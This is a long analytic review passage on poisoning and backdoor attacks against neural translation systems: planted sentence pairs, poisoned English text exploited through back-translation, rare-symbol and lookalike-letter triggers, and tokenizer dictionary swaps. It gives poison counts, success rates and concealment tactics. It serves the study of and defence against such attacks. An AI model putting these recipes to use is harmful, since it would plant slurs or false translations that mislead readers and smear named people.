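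The trigger "immigrant" is a single word, so it has no parts to test. For "help refugees", Xu and colleagues give only a few sample sentences with correct translations of "help" or "refugees", which show that a poisoned system can translate the parts correctly but not how often it does. Neither attack came with a count of errors on related words. Networks treat words with similar meanings similarly, so a system that has learned to write "illegal immigrants" might also start to write "illegal refugees" or "illegal migrants". This spillover seems the most likely way for an attack to fail the local requirement, and it would also make the attack easier to notice.

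### A system trained on 29.6 million pairs

A small training set favours the attacker, so Xu and colleagues repeated the "immigrant" attack on a much larger one. They rebuilt the German-English system that won the WMT contest in 2019, using the same design and public parallel data but no back-translated text. The data contained 29.6 million pairs, of which 6,356 contained a correct translation of "immigrant". The table gives their results and also shows the poison as a share of all training pairs and of the pairs that contain the trigger.

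| Poisoned pairs | Share of all pairs | Share of pairs with the trigger | Attack success rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 40.7 |
| 512 | 0.0017% | 7.5% | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.0035% | 13.9% | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 0.0069% | 24.4% | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.0138% | 39.2% | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 0.0277% | 56.3% | 96.4% | 40.6 |

The BLEU scores are the best evidence in this group of experiments that the backdoor leaves overall translation quality intact, because the system was as good as any of its time. The lowest score, 40.4, came from the run in which the attack hardly worked, so the backdoor can't have caused it. Where the attack succeeded in nine sentences out of ten, the scores were 40.8 and 40.6. Xu and colleagues give no margins of error, but differences of this size are normal between two clean systems.

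The attack succeeded in half of the test sentences when poisoned pairs made up a quarter of the training pairs with the trigger, and in 87% when they made up two fifths. If the network simply produced whichever translation was more common in training, the attack would fail until the poisoned pairs were in the majority. One possible reason for the higher success rates is that the poison and the test sentences came from the same pool, so the test sentences may resemble the poison more closely than the correct training pairs or an ordinary user's sentences do. If so, the attack would succeed less often in real use.

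The design also made the attack easier. The training data originally had 9,868 correct pairs for "immigrant", but Xu and colleagues removed 3,512 of them because the same pairs were in their test set or in the material for the poison. This was necessary for a fair test, but a real attacker would have had to overcome all 9,868 pairs rather than the remaining 6,356. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that planting 4,096 pairs would be costly and might take dozens of web pages. Since most planted pairs do not survive collection and filtering, the attacker would have to write far more than 4,096.

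The large system needed about 2,000 poisoned pairs to reach a success rate that the small system reached with about 30. It had 150 times as much training data, and that data included thousands of correct translations of the trigger, while the small system's had none. Xu and colleagues did not train a large system without those correct translations, so their results can't separate the effects of the two differences.

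Work on language models suggests that correct translations of the targeted name matter more than the total amount of clean data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changes with the amount of clean data. Its triggers were strings that the researchers added to the text, so the clean data contained no correct examples to counteract the poison. If the same holds for translation, a few dozen poisoned pairs might be enough to attack a new name, even in a system trained on tens of millions of pairs.

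### Poisoning the last stage of training

Few organisations can afford to train a large translation system from scratch, so many fine-tune an existing one, training it further on a smaller dataset from their own field. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the 2019 system, as released by its developers, on the translated talks and added poisoned pairs for "immigrant". With only 32 of these pairs, the attack succeeded nearly 80% of the time.

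The released system's large training set contained thousands of correct translations of the word, but they offered little protection. In a controlled comparison on smaller systems, Xu and colleagues added 128, 1,024 or 8,192 correct pairs, either in the first stage of training or mixed with the poison in a single stage. The attack succeeded more often when the correct pairs came first. Xu and colleagues think later training largely erases what the network learned earlier about a particular phrase. Clean training in the second stage also largely erases a backdoor planted in the first.

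An attacker's success therefore depends more on how many correct translations are in the last batch of training data than on how many are in all the data used to train the system. Companies that adapt a general system to medical or legal texts use such small batches, and if they collect some of the text from the web, a few dozen false pairs could be enough. However, a collection of 200,000 pairs is small enough for its owner to search for sensitive names and read every match. It is also less certain that this attack preserves general quality, since Xu and colleagues report no BLEU scores for the poisoned systems after fine-tuning.

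### Other words, other networks

Both of the main triggers concern migration, so Xu and colleagues tested whether the attack also works on other terms. They attacked ten names in the small system with 32 poisoned pairs each. They made the system add a link to a malicious website after the names of five organisations, including Google and Stanford University, and put "fraud" before the names of five historical figures, including Mozart and Aristotle. They tested each attack on 1,000 sentences and found it generally effective for all ten names.

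Xu and colleagues also tried ten adjectives in front of "immigrants", five flattering and five unflattering, and the flattering ones worked as well as the unflattering ones. Rare adjectives tended to work better than common ones, with a correlation of −0.47 between an adjective's frequency in the training data and its success rate. They suggest that the network learns a rare word mostly from the poisoned pairs, and so associates it with the trigger. The explanation is plausible, but with only ten adjectives, a correlation of this size would arise by chance about one time in six.

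In 2022, Wang and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original attack, repeated both kinds of attack on small German-English and Czech-English systems. They used eight triggers for each kind, including "vaccine", "CNN" and "Shakespeare". For the additions, they used 64 poisoned pairs per attack. They counted a translation as a success if the toxin appeared anywhere in it, a looser rule than in the earlier experiments.

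| Attack | Success, German | BLEU, German | Success, Czech | BLEU, Czech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | 25.7 | – | 14.6 |
| One word added | 89.1% | 25.5 | 89.3% | 14.6 |
| Several words added | 83.0% | 25.5 | 78.3% | 14.7 |
| One word replaced | 57.9% | 25.6 | 47.0% | 14.6 |

General quality again stayed within the normal variation between models. Replacing a word was clearly harder than adding one, because the toxin has to compete with the word it replaces, which is another form of collision. Several of the replacements had to displace a common expression, as when "New York Times" became "San Francisco Times", and the network had presumably seen the correct version many times. "Stop refugees" is an exception only because Xu and colleagues' small training set contained no correct translation of "help refugees". The figures are averages over very different cases. For the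 German replacements, the standard deviation between cases was 22 percentage points, so some phrases were probably easy to corrupt and others hard.

The design of the network also has some effect on how easily it can be poisoned. Xu and colleagues compared the Transformer with two older designs, a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, and a convolutional network, which processes short stretches of text in parallel. The Transformer translated best, with a BLEU score of 29.6 against 26.9 for the convolutional network and 25.2 for the recurrent one. It was also the easiest to poison at every poisoning budget, and the recurrent network was the hardest. Size does not explain this, because the Transformer was the smallest of the three, with 61 million parameters. They suggest that a network that learns translations better also learns false ones better.

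Three designs are too few to establish a rule, and the Czech results show that a low BLEU score does not protect a system from the attack. The Czech system scored only 14.6 but produced the added word as often as the much better German one. The two scores come from different languages and test sets, so they are only loosely comparable. The attack's success seems to depend on how readily a network learns a pattern from a few examples, and a system that does this well can still translate poorly for lack of data.

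### Poison that does not contain the trigger

The poison in these experiments is easy to find once someone has noticed a false translation. A developer who learns that the model repeatedly translates the German word for "immigrants" as "illegal immigrants" can search the training data for that word and compare its translations. Wallace and colleagues asked whether an attacker could prevent this by leaving the trigger out of the poison.

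The attacks targeted a Transformer trained on 160,239 German-English pairs from talks. The main attack aimed to change "iced coffee" to "hot coffee", and a second aimed to change "beef burger" to "fish burger". The first experiments used the open method, with up to 50 edited pairs that contained both the trigger and the false translation. With more than 30 such pairs, or about 0.02% of the training data, the iced coffee attack always succeeded.

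The researchers then made a concealed version of the attack. A program took the open examples and replaced the words that would reveal the attack, choosing substitutes that it estimated would still push the network towards the false translation. The concealed examples could contain "coffee" but not "iced" or "hot". They were less well hidden than the poison in the researchers' attacks on other kinds of language model, which shared no words with the trigger.

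Concealment made the attack much weaker. It began to work only with more than 50 examples, and with up to 150 the success rate rose to just over 40%. The researchers reached 150 by repeating the same examples several times, which would be hard to do on the web because developers routinely delete duplicates. The program also needs models that closely resemble the victim, so the attacker must know roughly how the victim is built and what data it learns from, unlike the outsider in Xu and colleagues' attack. The altered sentences are often not fluent, so a quality filter might reject them.

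Wallace and colleagues tested on only 36 sentences, so the figures are rough. If all 36 translations contain the attacker's phrase, the true rate could be as low as 92%, and a result of 15 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 58%. At least some of the sentences were also short and simple. Wallace and colleagues report no BLEU score for the poisoned translator. They measured general quality only in a separate experiment, with a classifier that judges whether a film review is positive, and its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.7% at most. Their work shows that a small number of false pairs can control the translation of a natural phrase, but evidence that other translations stay the same has to come from the experiments with BLEU scores.

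### Common and rare triggers

How common the trigger is affects the price of an attack, its reach and its chance of discovery. The search that Xu and colleagues made for test sentences gives an idea of the range. The table turns their counts into frequencies and adds the chance that a test set of the same size as theirs would contain the trigger, if its sentences were a random sample. (They had discarded duplicates, so the true frequencies are somewhat higher.)

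| | "Immigrant" | "Help refugees" |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs found among about 105 million | 15,296 | 256 |
| Frequency per million pairs | 146 | 2.4 |
| Chance of appearing among 2,213 sentences | 28% | 0.5% |

An attack on "immigrant" reaches sixty times as many sentences as one on "help refugees". In a large system, though, it takes thousands of poisoned pairs to outweigh the thousands of correct translations, and someone could discover any of those pairs. Developers are also more likely to come across the trigger in a test, and bilingual readers are more likely to see the mistranslation and complain. An attack on "help refugees" needs far fewer poisoned pairs, at least in a small system, and a routine test will almost never include the phrase, but the mistranslation appears in only two or three sentences per million.

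An attack that reaches few readers can still do harm. The name of a small company may appear in only one translated sentence in ten million, but a bank deciding on a loan might read that sentence. A rare trigger has few disadvantages for an attacker with one victim and a known group of readers. The trade-off mainly constrains attackers who want to influence the general public.

A trigger is easier to poison when it is rare in the training data, but the attack affects more translations when people later translate the trigger often. An attacker can sometimes get both by poisoning a name while it is still obscure, because such a name can become one of the most frequent in the news within weeks. Xu and colleagues give "COVID-19" and the names of rising politicians as examples of expressions that users may need translated even though they were absent from the training data. The attacker has to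 guess correctly which names will matter and plant the poison before the developers collect their data. The advantage is also temporary, because correct translations accumulate on the web once the name is in the news, and they will compete with the poison the next time the developers train the system.

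## Experiments with poisoned text in one language

An attacker who plants false sentence pairs has to publish pages in two languages and get the pairs past a parallel data miner, which rejected about two thirds of them in the trial by Xu and colleagues. Text in one language avoids that check because it doesn't need a matching translation. In 2021, Wang and colleagues attacked German-to-English systems by poisoning only the English text used for back-translation, in which an English-to-German model translates the text to make extra training pairs. The attacker needs no German, but no longer controls the German half of each pair.

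### What happens to a planted word

Suppose the attacker wants "Albert Einstein" to become "reprobate Albert Einstein" and publishes English sentences containing the longer phrase. The developers' English-to-German model, called the reverse model, translates them into German. If it translates accurately, the German sentence contains a word for "reprobate", such as "ruchlos", and the pair is a correct translation. The attacker gets the pair needed for the attack only if the reverse model leaves that word out.

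| Reverse model's treatment of the toxin | German side | English side | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translates it | "der ruchlose Albert Einstein" | "reprobate Albert Einstein" | "ruchlos" means "reprobate" |
| Omits it | "Albert Einstein" | "reprobate Albert Einstein" | Einstein's name is translated with "reprobate" |

An attacker who poisons parallel data would write a pair like the one in the bottom row by hand, but here the developers' own software produces it from an English sentence.

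Back-translation works well because it keeps the human-written sentence on the target side, so the model's errors enter training only as input. *Back-Translation Still Matters* (Bathla, Singla and Singla, 2026) describes this as the method's defining property. A clumsy German sentence does little harm because the system never learns to write it. But the same property leaves back-translation open to this attack, because the method relies on sound English sentences and the attacker has falsified them.

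Wang and colleagues tested two variants of the attack. In the simple one, called injection, the attacker adds the toxin to English sentences about the target without controlling whether the reverse model omits it. In the refined one, called smuggling, the attacker uses only sentences from which the reverse model drops the toxin, so all the resulting pairs are asymmetric.

The simple variant can have some effect even when the reverse model translates the toxin. A translation system writes one word at a time, choosing each based on the German sentence and the English words already written. If "reprobate Albert Einstein" occurs often enough in training, the phrase becomes more probable in the English output, regardless of the German sentence. This influence is indirect, and every correct translation of the name in the training data weakens it.

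### Why translation models omit words

Researchers call the omission of source words under-translation. Wang and colleagues used two commercial systems to translate a sentence about "reprobate Albert Einstein" into German, French and Chinese. Five of the six translations left out "reprobate". The sixth, in French, attached it to the wrong noun, producing "prix Nobel de réprobation". They chose this sentence as an illustration, and omission was much rarer in their experiments. Between 1.7% and 19.4% of ordinary poisoned sentences lost the toxin in back-translation, depending on the phrase.

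Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Addressing the Under-Translation Problem from the Perspective of Decoding Objective*, trace the omissions to the way systems choose their output. A system typically compares several candidate translations *Y* of a source sentence *X* and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{\log P(Y \mid X)}{|Y|^{\alpha}}$$

where |*Y*| is the length of the candidate and *α* is usually about 1. The score is then an average over words, and a word that the model is unsure of pulls it down. Suppose a candidate has ten words, each with a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is −0.22. Adding an eleventh word with a probability of 0.2 lowers the average to −0.35, so the system prefers the incomplete translation unless the omission makes the rest of the sentence at least 3.5 times less probable. A model does become less confident about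 ending a sentence when something is missing, but Shao and colleagues found that this penalty is often too small.

Words with many possible translations are affected most, because the model divides the probability among those translations. To test this, Shao and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial language of three words, one of which had a fairly predictable translation and another a very unpredictable one. Of 1,000 test sentences, 53 came out too short and 12 too long. The unpredictable word made up 37.2% of the words in the sentences that came out too short, compared with 32.9% overall. Wang and colleagues found a corresponding pattern when they attacked Einstein's name with twelve different toxins. Toxins with less predictable translations tended to succeed more often, as did toxins that the reverse model omitted more often.

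Newer networks also omit words, and Shao and colleagues worked on omissions by a translator built on the language model Llama 2. But a stronger model used for back-translation today would probably drop fewer words and so give an attacker fewer asymmetric pairs.

### Four attacks on a small system

Wang and colleagues trained the small system on about 200,000 sentence pairs from translated talks and an equal number of English news sentences. For each attack, they added 1,024 poisoned sentences, about 0.5% of the English-only text, with the toxin before the trigger. They then translated German Wikipedia sentences that contained the trigger and counted how many translations included the toxin.

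| Phrase planted | Clean sentences with the trigger word | Toxin lost by chance | Success, simple | Success, refined | BLEU, simple | BLEU, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dopey Albert Einstein" | 21 | 6.8% | 68.8% | 50.4% | 23.3 | 23.7 |
| "madman Van Gogh" | 14 | 19.4% | 91.8% | 92.9% | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| "wholesome cigarette" | 77 | 1.7% | 55.6% | 53.5% | 22.7 | 23.2 |
| "flat earth" | 342 | 3.1% | 2.6% | 40.1% | 23.4 | 23.0 |

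(The second column adds up how often the word occurs in the clean pairs and in the clean English text.)

The refinement brought no clear gain for three of the four phrases, and the simple variant did better for Einstein. The 18-point gap is too large to attribute to the choice of the 139 test sentences. It may reflect chance differences between training runs or less variety in the refined sentences.

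The "cigarette" result is the most surprising. The attack succeeded more than 50% of the time, even though only about 17 of the 1,024 simple sentences lost the toxin in back-translation and the clean data contained "cigarette" 77 times. The other thousand or so pairs were translated correctly, but they probably contributed by making "wholesome cigarette" a familiar English phrase.

That indirect effect was not enough for "flat earth", where the poison competed with many correct translations of both words. Only the refined variant overcame them. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues found that requiring the omission alone raised success on this phrase from almost nothing to 43%, which is good evidence that the asymmetry makes the attack succeed.

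The refinement also matters when the attacker has less text. With 64 poisoned sentences, the simple variant succeeded less than 10% of the time for every phrase. The refined variant still had some success, but attacks on parallel data succeed much more often with a similar number of poisoned sentences.

In their 2022 experiments, Wang and colleagues also attacked the same eight triggers through English-only text, which allows a fairer comparison of the two routes. Adding one word through 64 poisoned pairs had succeeded about 89% of the time in both languages. With 1,024 English sentences, the simple variant's average success rate was 34.1% for German and 38.4% for Czech, and the refined variant's was 63.8% for both. Poisoning English text therefore took sixteen times as many examples and succeeded less often. It could still be the easier route in practice if English sentences are much easier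 to get into a training set than matched pairs, but neither experiment measured this.

### A system trained on ten million examples

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on Einstein with a system trained on 5 million sentence pairs and 5 million English sentences. The simple variant almost completely failed, with a success rate of 0.7% at 1,024 poisoned sentences. The refined variant had what they describe as non-trivial success starting at 256 poisoned sentences.

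Einstein's name occurred 724 times in the large system's clean data and 21 times in the small system's. If the reverse model had dropped "dopey" as often as in the small experiment, the simple variant would have produced only about 70 asymmetric pairs, against 724 correct examples. The larger reverse model was presumably better and dropped the word less often, which would make the number even smaller. The 256 refined sentences made up about a quarter of all the sentences with the name, which is close to the share of poison at which Xu and colleagues reached a success rate of about 50% on their large system.

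Wang and colleagues say that the 1,024 poisoned sentences are 0.02% of the training set, but this counts only half of the data. They are about 0.01% of all 10 million training examples. An attacker would need to get all of them into the sample that the developers use. The experiment put them there directly, so it does not show how much text an outsider would have to publish.

Keeping the reverse model private gives developers little protection. The refined variant worked nearly as well when the researchers used Google Translate instead of the developers' model to predict the omissions, although a poor substitute weakened it. Strong systems therefore seem to drop many of the same words.

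### Memorised phrases and word order

Wang and colleagues examined attention weights to see how a poisoned system produces the false word. These weights show how strongly the system draws on each part of the German sentence when it writes each English word. The researchers compared three poisoned models on a German sentence meaning "In 1923 Albert Einstein visited the laboratory".

In the small system with 64 poisoned sentences and the large system with 1,024, the word "dopey" drew mainly on the German name, so these models had apparently learned "dopey" as part of the name's translation. In the small system with 1,024 poisoned sentences, only the first fragment of "dopey" drew on the German words. The rest of the phrase, including "Albert Einstein", drew mainly on the full stop or the end-of-sentence marker. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had memorised the whole phrase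 and was reproducing it instead of translating.

Other work partly supports that reading. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that the end marker or final punctuation carries almost no information into the translation. A network that attends to it in effect ignores the source and relies on the words it has already generated. However, their German-English models did this for 24% of nouns and 16% of proper names without having been poisoned. They also typically did it for the later fragments of a split word, so the second half of "dopey" would probably have behaved the same way in a clean model. "Albert" is stronger evidence, since a system would normally take a first name from the source. Still, a map of one sentence in each model is weak evidence for a general mechanism.

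Memorisation would also help to explain why, in the simple attacks on the small system, a toxin was easier to plant after the name than before it. Wang and colleagues point out that the system writes its English output from left to right. In the poisoned sentences, a toxin after the name always follows "Albert Einstein", which gives the system a fixed cue, whereas a toxin before the name has to follow "the famous physicist" in one sentence and "a letter from" in another.

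Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, found a similar dependence on what comes first in an ordinary English-German system trained on 48.2 million pairs. They counted a translation as memorised if the system reproduced it exactly from the first three quarters or less of the source sentence, and found 520 such cases among 208,242 training examples. When they replaced a later word of the source, the output stayed the same 52% of the time, compared with 17% for an earlier word and 8% for the first word. The system had learned to translate "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses" without the last two words, and it still left out the ending when "Spanish" became "Summer". The parallel is loose because these tests changed the English input, whereas the explanation for the planted words concerns the output, but they show that a memorised translation can also corrupt sentences that differ slightly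 from the original.

The easier position, after the name, may not help an attacker. "Albert Einstein reprobate said" is bad English, so a reader would notice it sooner than "reprobate Albert Einstein said". A longer insertion such as "disgraced German academic" reads naturally after the name, but the reverse model is less likely to omit a whole phrase, so Wang and colleagues tested the refined variant only with single words in 2022.

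### How well the attack stays hidden

The best evidence that poisoning leaves general quality intact comes from the large system, which scored 33.5 BLEU on a standard news test when poisoned and 33.1 when clean. With only one score for each, there is no reason to think that the poison helped.

The evidence is weaker for the small system. The eight poisoned models scored between 22.7 and 23.7, but Wang and colleagues give no score for a clean model with the same amount of back-translated news. The only score they give for comparison is 18.9, for a model trained on the talks alone. Most of the improvement presumably came from the news text, since the test set was also news. Developers who compared the system before and after adding the English text would see a gain of about four points and could easily overlook a small loss caused by the poison.

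The 2022 experiments also lack a clean model trained with back-translated text. The clean German model, which had none, scored 25.7 BLEU, while the poisoned ones averaged 27.0. But Wang and colleagues retrained the systems after a filter had removed most of the poison. For the refined German attacks, the success rate fell from 63.8% to 10.7% and BLEU remained at 27.0. This is close to the missing comparison and suggests that the poison did little or no harm to general quality.

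None of these experiments measured local intactness, and the memorised phrase gives a reason to doubt it. If a system has stored "dopey Albert Einstein" as a unit, it might add Einstein's name when translating a German sentence that describes someone else as dopey. The attack on "earth" could also affect sentences about soil, because German "Erde" means both the planet and soil, so "flat earth" could appear in a text about gardening. Counting the toxin anywhere in the output cannot reveal such side effects, and may count a legitimate "flat" in a sentence about the earth as a successful attack.

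This method can also cause fewer kinds of mistranslation than poisoning sentence pairs. If the reverse model omits a word from the German, the system can learn to add that word, but an omission alone cannot teach it to turn "help refugees" into "stop refugees". An accurate reverse model would translate "stop" into German, and one that omitted it would leave no German verb for the system to mistranslate as "stop". The published tests of this method all concern additions.

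Wang and colleagues used German to stand in for a language with little data and left real cases to future work. They expect such languages to be more vulnerable because developers will use whatever text they can find. (*Backdoor Attack on Multilingual Machine Translation* covers a real case, Malay-Javanese, but with poisoned parallel data.) Current practice lends this worry some support. Bathla and colleagues adapted language models to Odia and Swahili with 1,000 sentence pairs and 40,000 sentences in each language. For translation into these languages, back-translation beat further training on the same text by 7.7 and 16.4 points on a 100-point neural metric, which gives developers a strong incentive to use it. Alastruey and colleagues back-translated samples of a general web crawl for their 1,600-language system. They filtered the results by how similar the two sides were in meaning, but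 a pair with one missing adjective might well pass this check.

However, a poor reverse model does not necessarily help the attacker. For the attack to work, the model has to drop the toxin and keep the name, and a model that barely knows the language may lose or garble both. In the method that Bathla and colleagues used, the model also translates each batch of text afresh as it trains, so a word it omits early on may reappear later.

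## Experiments with triggers added to the input

An attacker can also tie a backdoor to a trigger that ordinary text never contains, such as a stray symbol or a letter from another alphabet. Someone then has to add the trigger to each text that the system should mistranslate. Several groups have tested such attacks on translation systems, and nearly all the backdoored models' BLEU scores stayed close to those of clean models. This is expected, because a test set without the trigger cannot activate the backdoor. It is harder to keep people from noticing the altered source text or the strange translation.

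### Five attacks and their results

Two groups made a translation system insert a whole sentence into its output. In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) taught an English-German system to add "Ich liebe Deutsch" ("I love German") to an otherwise correct translation. They tried four triggers: an invisible character, two kinds of substitute word and an unusual verb tense. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) made an English-French system insert a sentence that offered more information about "the election" on "our website". One trigger replaced the first three letters of the source sentence with lookalike characters, and the other was an extra sentence that a language model wrote to continue the original text.

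The other attacks change or remove words. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (Chen, Cheng and Huang, 2023) replaced pronouns such as "him" with the surname "Brunson" and taught the system to translate the name as a slur. In *Data Poisoning Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation to Truncate Translation* (Li, Hu and Luo, 2024), a symbol such as "#" makes the translation break off. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) altered only the tokenizer, the component that splits text into units the network can process, and poisoned no data.

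| Study | Languages | Poisoned share (pairs) | Counted as success | Success rate | BLEU change on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNL* | English to German | Over 0.6% (27,000) | Output contains the whole added sentence | Over 90% for three triggers, 73% for the fourth | Loss under 0.2 for the first three |
| Li and colleagues, lookalike letters | English to French | 0.05–1% (20,000–408,000) | Output contains the attacker's sentence | Near 100% | +0.32 on average |
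| Li and colleagues, generated sentence | English to French | 0.2% (82,000) | Same | Over 92% | Close to zero |
| Chen, Cheng and Huang | English to German | 0.02–0.2% (900–9,000) | Output contains the slur | 90–97% | −0.02 to −0.03 |
| Chen, Cheng and Huang | English to Czech | 0.02–0.2% (200–2,000) | Same | 81–94% | −0.02 to −0.05 |
| Li, Hu and Luo | German to English | 0.1% (183) | Output is an incomplete part of the normal translation | 99% | −0.13 or −0.75 |
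| Li, Hu and Luo | Mongolian to Chinese | 0.1% (329) | Same | 99% | −0.33 or −0.78 |
| Huang and colleagues | English to German | None | Output resembles the original but has the attacker's change | 100% | 0.00 |

(The figures for Chen, Cheng and Huang are for Transformers trained from scratch and tested on standard sentences with the name inserted. Where Li, Hu and Luo have two BLEU figures, the smaller loss is for a Transformer and the larger for a convolutional network.)

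Li and colleagues' attack with lookalike letters already succeeded close to 100% of the time at the lowest poisoning rate they tried. That rate still meant more than 20,000 poisoned pairs, so their experiment doesn't show how few would have been enough. All the groups that poisoned data put the poisoned pairs directly into the training set.

Li and colleagues stress that they installed their backdoor with a single epoch of fine-tuning, but an epoch is one full pass through the training data, and theirs apparently had 40.8 million sentence pairs. Chen, Cheng and Huang fine-tuned their German system more briefly and had less success. When they poisoned 0.02% of the training data, the attack worked in 31% of the standard test sentences, compared with 90% when they trained from scratch. Poisoning 0.2% raised the fine-tuned system's rate to 77%. They suggest that a network needs more than a few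 updates to learn a link between two words it has never seen.

They attacked summarisation in a similar way, fine-tuning an existing model on 287,000 news articles, again with "Brunson" as the trigger. The model output a slur in one version and a message that it could not summarise the text in another. As in translation, the slur appeared more often as the share of poisoned examples grew.

### Why rare triggers work best

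The truncation experiments show most clearly how the attack depends on the trigger's rarity. Li, Hu and Luo trained separate German-English systems with different symbols as the trigger, poisoning 0.1% of the training data each time, and inserted the symbol in the middle of the test sentences. A truncated translation lacks much of the reference text, so a low BLEU score here means the attack worked.

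| Trigger | Occurrences in the training data | BLEU with the trigger inserted (Transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| # | Fewer than 10 | 13.2 |
| / | Fewer than 5,000 | 15.9 |
| - | Fewer than 5,000 | 19.4 |
| . | About 20,000 | 29.8 |
| , | About 20,000 | 32.1 |

A clean model scored 32.6 on the sentences with "#", so the symbol itself barely lowers the score. The comma failed as a trigger because the training data already contained too many correct examples, which also made "flat earth" hard to poison.

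A common trigger can also damage general quality. *BadNL* used verb tenses as triggers in attacks on a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive. The future perfect continuous ("will have been losing") worked almost every time and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. With the present perfect, which already occurred in 44% of the reviews, both the success rate and the accuracy on ordinary reviews dropped by about 10%, presumably because the classifier mistook some ordinary reviews for triggered ones. An attacker therefore has a strong reason to choose a rare trigger, which also protects the test score.

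Lookalike letters can make a trigger especially easy for the network to learn. A tokenizer that doesn't recognise a character typically replaces it with a general marker for unknown text, so the same marker appears in the same place in every poisoned sentence. However, an ordinary sentence that starts with unsupported characters might set off the backdoor by accident.

The position of the trigger also matters. Li and colleagues poisoned only the beginnings of sentences, and their attack worked 99.8% of the time with three lookalike letters at the start, 35.6% with them at a random position, and 5.7% with them at the end. Chen, Cheng and Huang found a similar pattern when they tried to replace the whole translation with a fascist slogan. Their best version succeeded 99.5% of the time with the name at the start, but only 28.5% with the name at the end.

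### Backdoors that respond to names

People already use the name "Brunson" in their writing, but the researchers had inserted it into the training and test sentences themselves. To test the attack on natural text, they collected 1,000 real tweets containing the name. The German Transformer produced the slur for 88% of them with 0.02% poison and for 94% with 0.2%. The convolutional network did so for only 55% and 76%, although it had done nearly as well as the Transformer on the edited test sentences. The attack with the fascist slogan worked for at most 53% of the tweets. Tests in which researchers insert the trigger themselves can thus overstate how well an attack would work on text that other people write.

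Chen, Cheng and Huang also tried to attack many words at once. Tokenizers often split a rare name into pieces, so "Brunson", "Watson" and "Jackson" share the piece "son". With 1,000 poisoned examples of each name, the system translated 12 other words ending in "son" as the slur. With 3,000 examples of each, the number rose to 58, while the average success rate fell from 83% to 80%. BLEU was at most 0.09 lower than the clean model's.

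They present the extra triggers as an advantage, because a defender cannot just search for one fixed word. But most of the examples they list, such as "mherson" and "rememberson", are not real words, so few users would type them. If the effect reached real surnames, local intactness would fail, because people with no connection to the target would find a slur in place of their names, and some of them would complain.

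### A backdoor in the tokenizer

The tokenizer looks up each word or piece of a word in its dictionary and passes only its number to the network, which has learned what each number stands for. If someone changes the dictionary so that a name leads to the number for a different word, the network correctly translates the sentence as if the user had written that word instead of the name.

Huang and colleagues did this to three public English-German models with different kinds of tokenizer. In one attack, "Hillary Clinton" became "normal person", so readers of a headline about Clinton's lead over Bernie Sanders could no longer tell who was ahead. In the other, the tokenizer inserted "trash" before "Trump". Both attacks succeeded every time, and BLEU on sentences without the triggers stayed the same to two decimal places.

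The network's parameters are unchanged, so a sentence that produces the same numbers as before gets the same translation. On test sentences that mention the targets, replacing the name lowered BLEU by 0.24 to 0.91 points, and inserting a single word into every sentence lowered it by 2.36 to 5.45.

The replacement attack may also make the system mistranslate common words, which these scores may not reflect. Huang and colleagues describe the attack as swapping two dictionary entries. If "Clinton" gets the number for "person", then "person" should get the number for "Clinton", and the system would also mistranslate "person". The researchers measured the unchanged BLEU scores on sentences "excluding the triggers", and they use "trigger" for the replacement words as well as the names, so they may have left out the sentences with this error.

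Inspecting the training data does not reveal this attack, because the data contain no poison. Comparing the parameters with those of the original model, or searching them for suspicious patterns, does not help either, because the attack leaves them unchanged. A provider has to check the whole package, including the tokenizer's files. This is easy if a trustworthy original exists, because any difference between the two dictionaries is visible. It is harder if the attacker presents the model as a new one, and impossible for a customer who only uses a translation service over the internet. Huang and colleagues suggest that model-sharing sites verify who uploads a model. They also consider testing every upload for strange behaviour, but say this would be expensive and could still miss a trigger.

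Unlike the attacker in most of the earlier experiments, who plants text on the web, this attacker has to persuade people to download an altered model or use a service that runs one. But the attack needs no training, and it doesn't depend on crawlers collecting planted text or filters keeping it.

### Why the BLEU scores are weak evidence

Unlike the word "immigrant", a "#" in the middle of a sentence or a mathematical symbol in place of an "n" will almost never appear in a test set. The test score can therefore fall only if the poisoned examples have made ordinary translation worse or if the backdoor activates without its trigger. When only 0.1% of the training data is poisoned and the poisoned examples are otherwise good translations, they are unlikely to do much harm to ordinary translation.

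BLEU would also miss occasional false alarms. Suppose the English-French system wrongly added its ten-word sentence to 1 in 100 ordinary translations averaging 27 words. The output would grow by about 0.4%, and a score of 44 would fall by less than 0.2 points. The poisoned systems with the lookalike trigger scored 0.32 points higher on average than the clean one, so a loss that small could easily fall within the normal variation between training runs. But people would soon notice a stray sentence about an election in 1 of every 100 translations. Counting such sentences directly in a large sample of ordinary translations would be a much better test.

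The scores for the truncation attack are the least convincing evidence that overall quality stays intact. Li, Hu and Luo describe a loss of less than 1 BLEU point as almost no effect, but their convolutional networks lost 0.75 and 0.78 points. That is several times the variation of 0.2 that Wang, He and colleagues reported for clean German-English models, and a developer might well investigate it. Each system has only one score, so it is hard to tell whether the poison caused the loss. The Transformers lost 0.13 and 0.33 points, which is closer to normal variation.

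### What gives the trigger away

Adding a trigger makes sense when the author of the text benefits from a false translation. For example, Huang and colleagues describe an inflammatory German post that looks harmless to a moderator who reads only the English translation. Adding a trigger makes much less sense for an attacker who wants to change how foreign readers see news reports that other people write.

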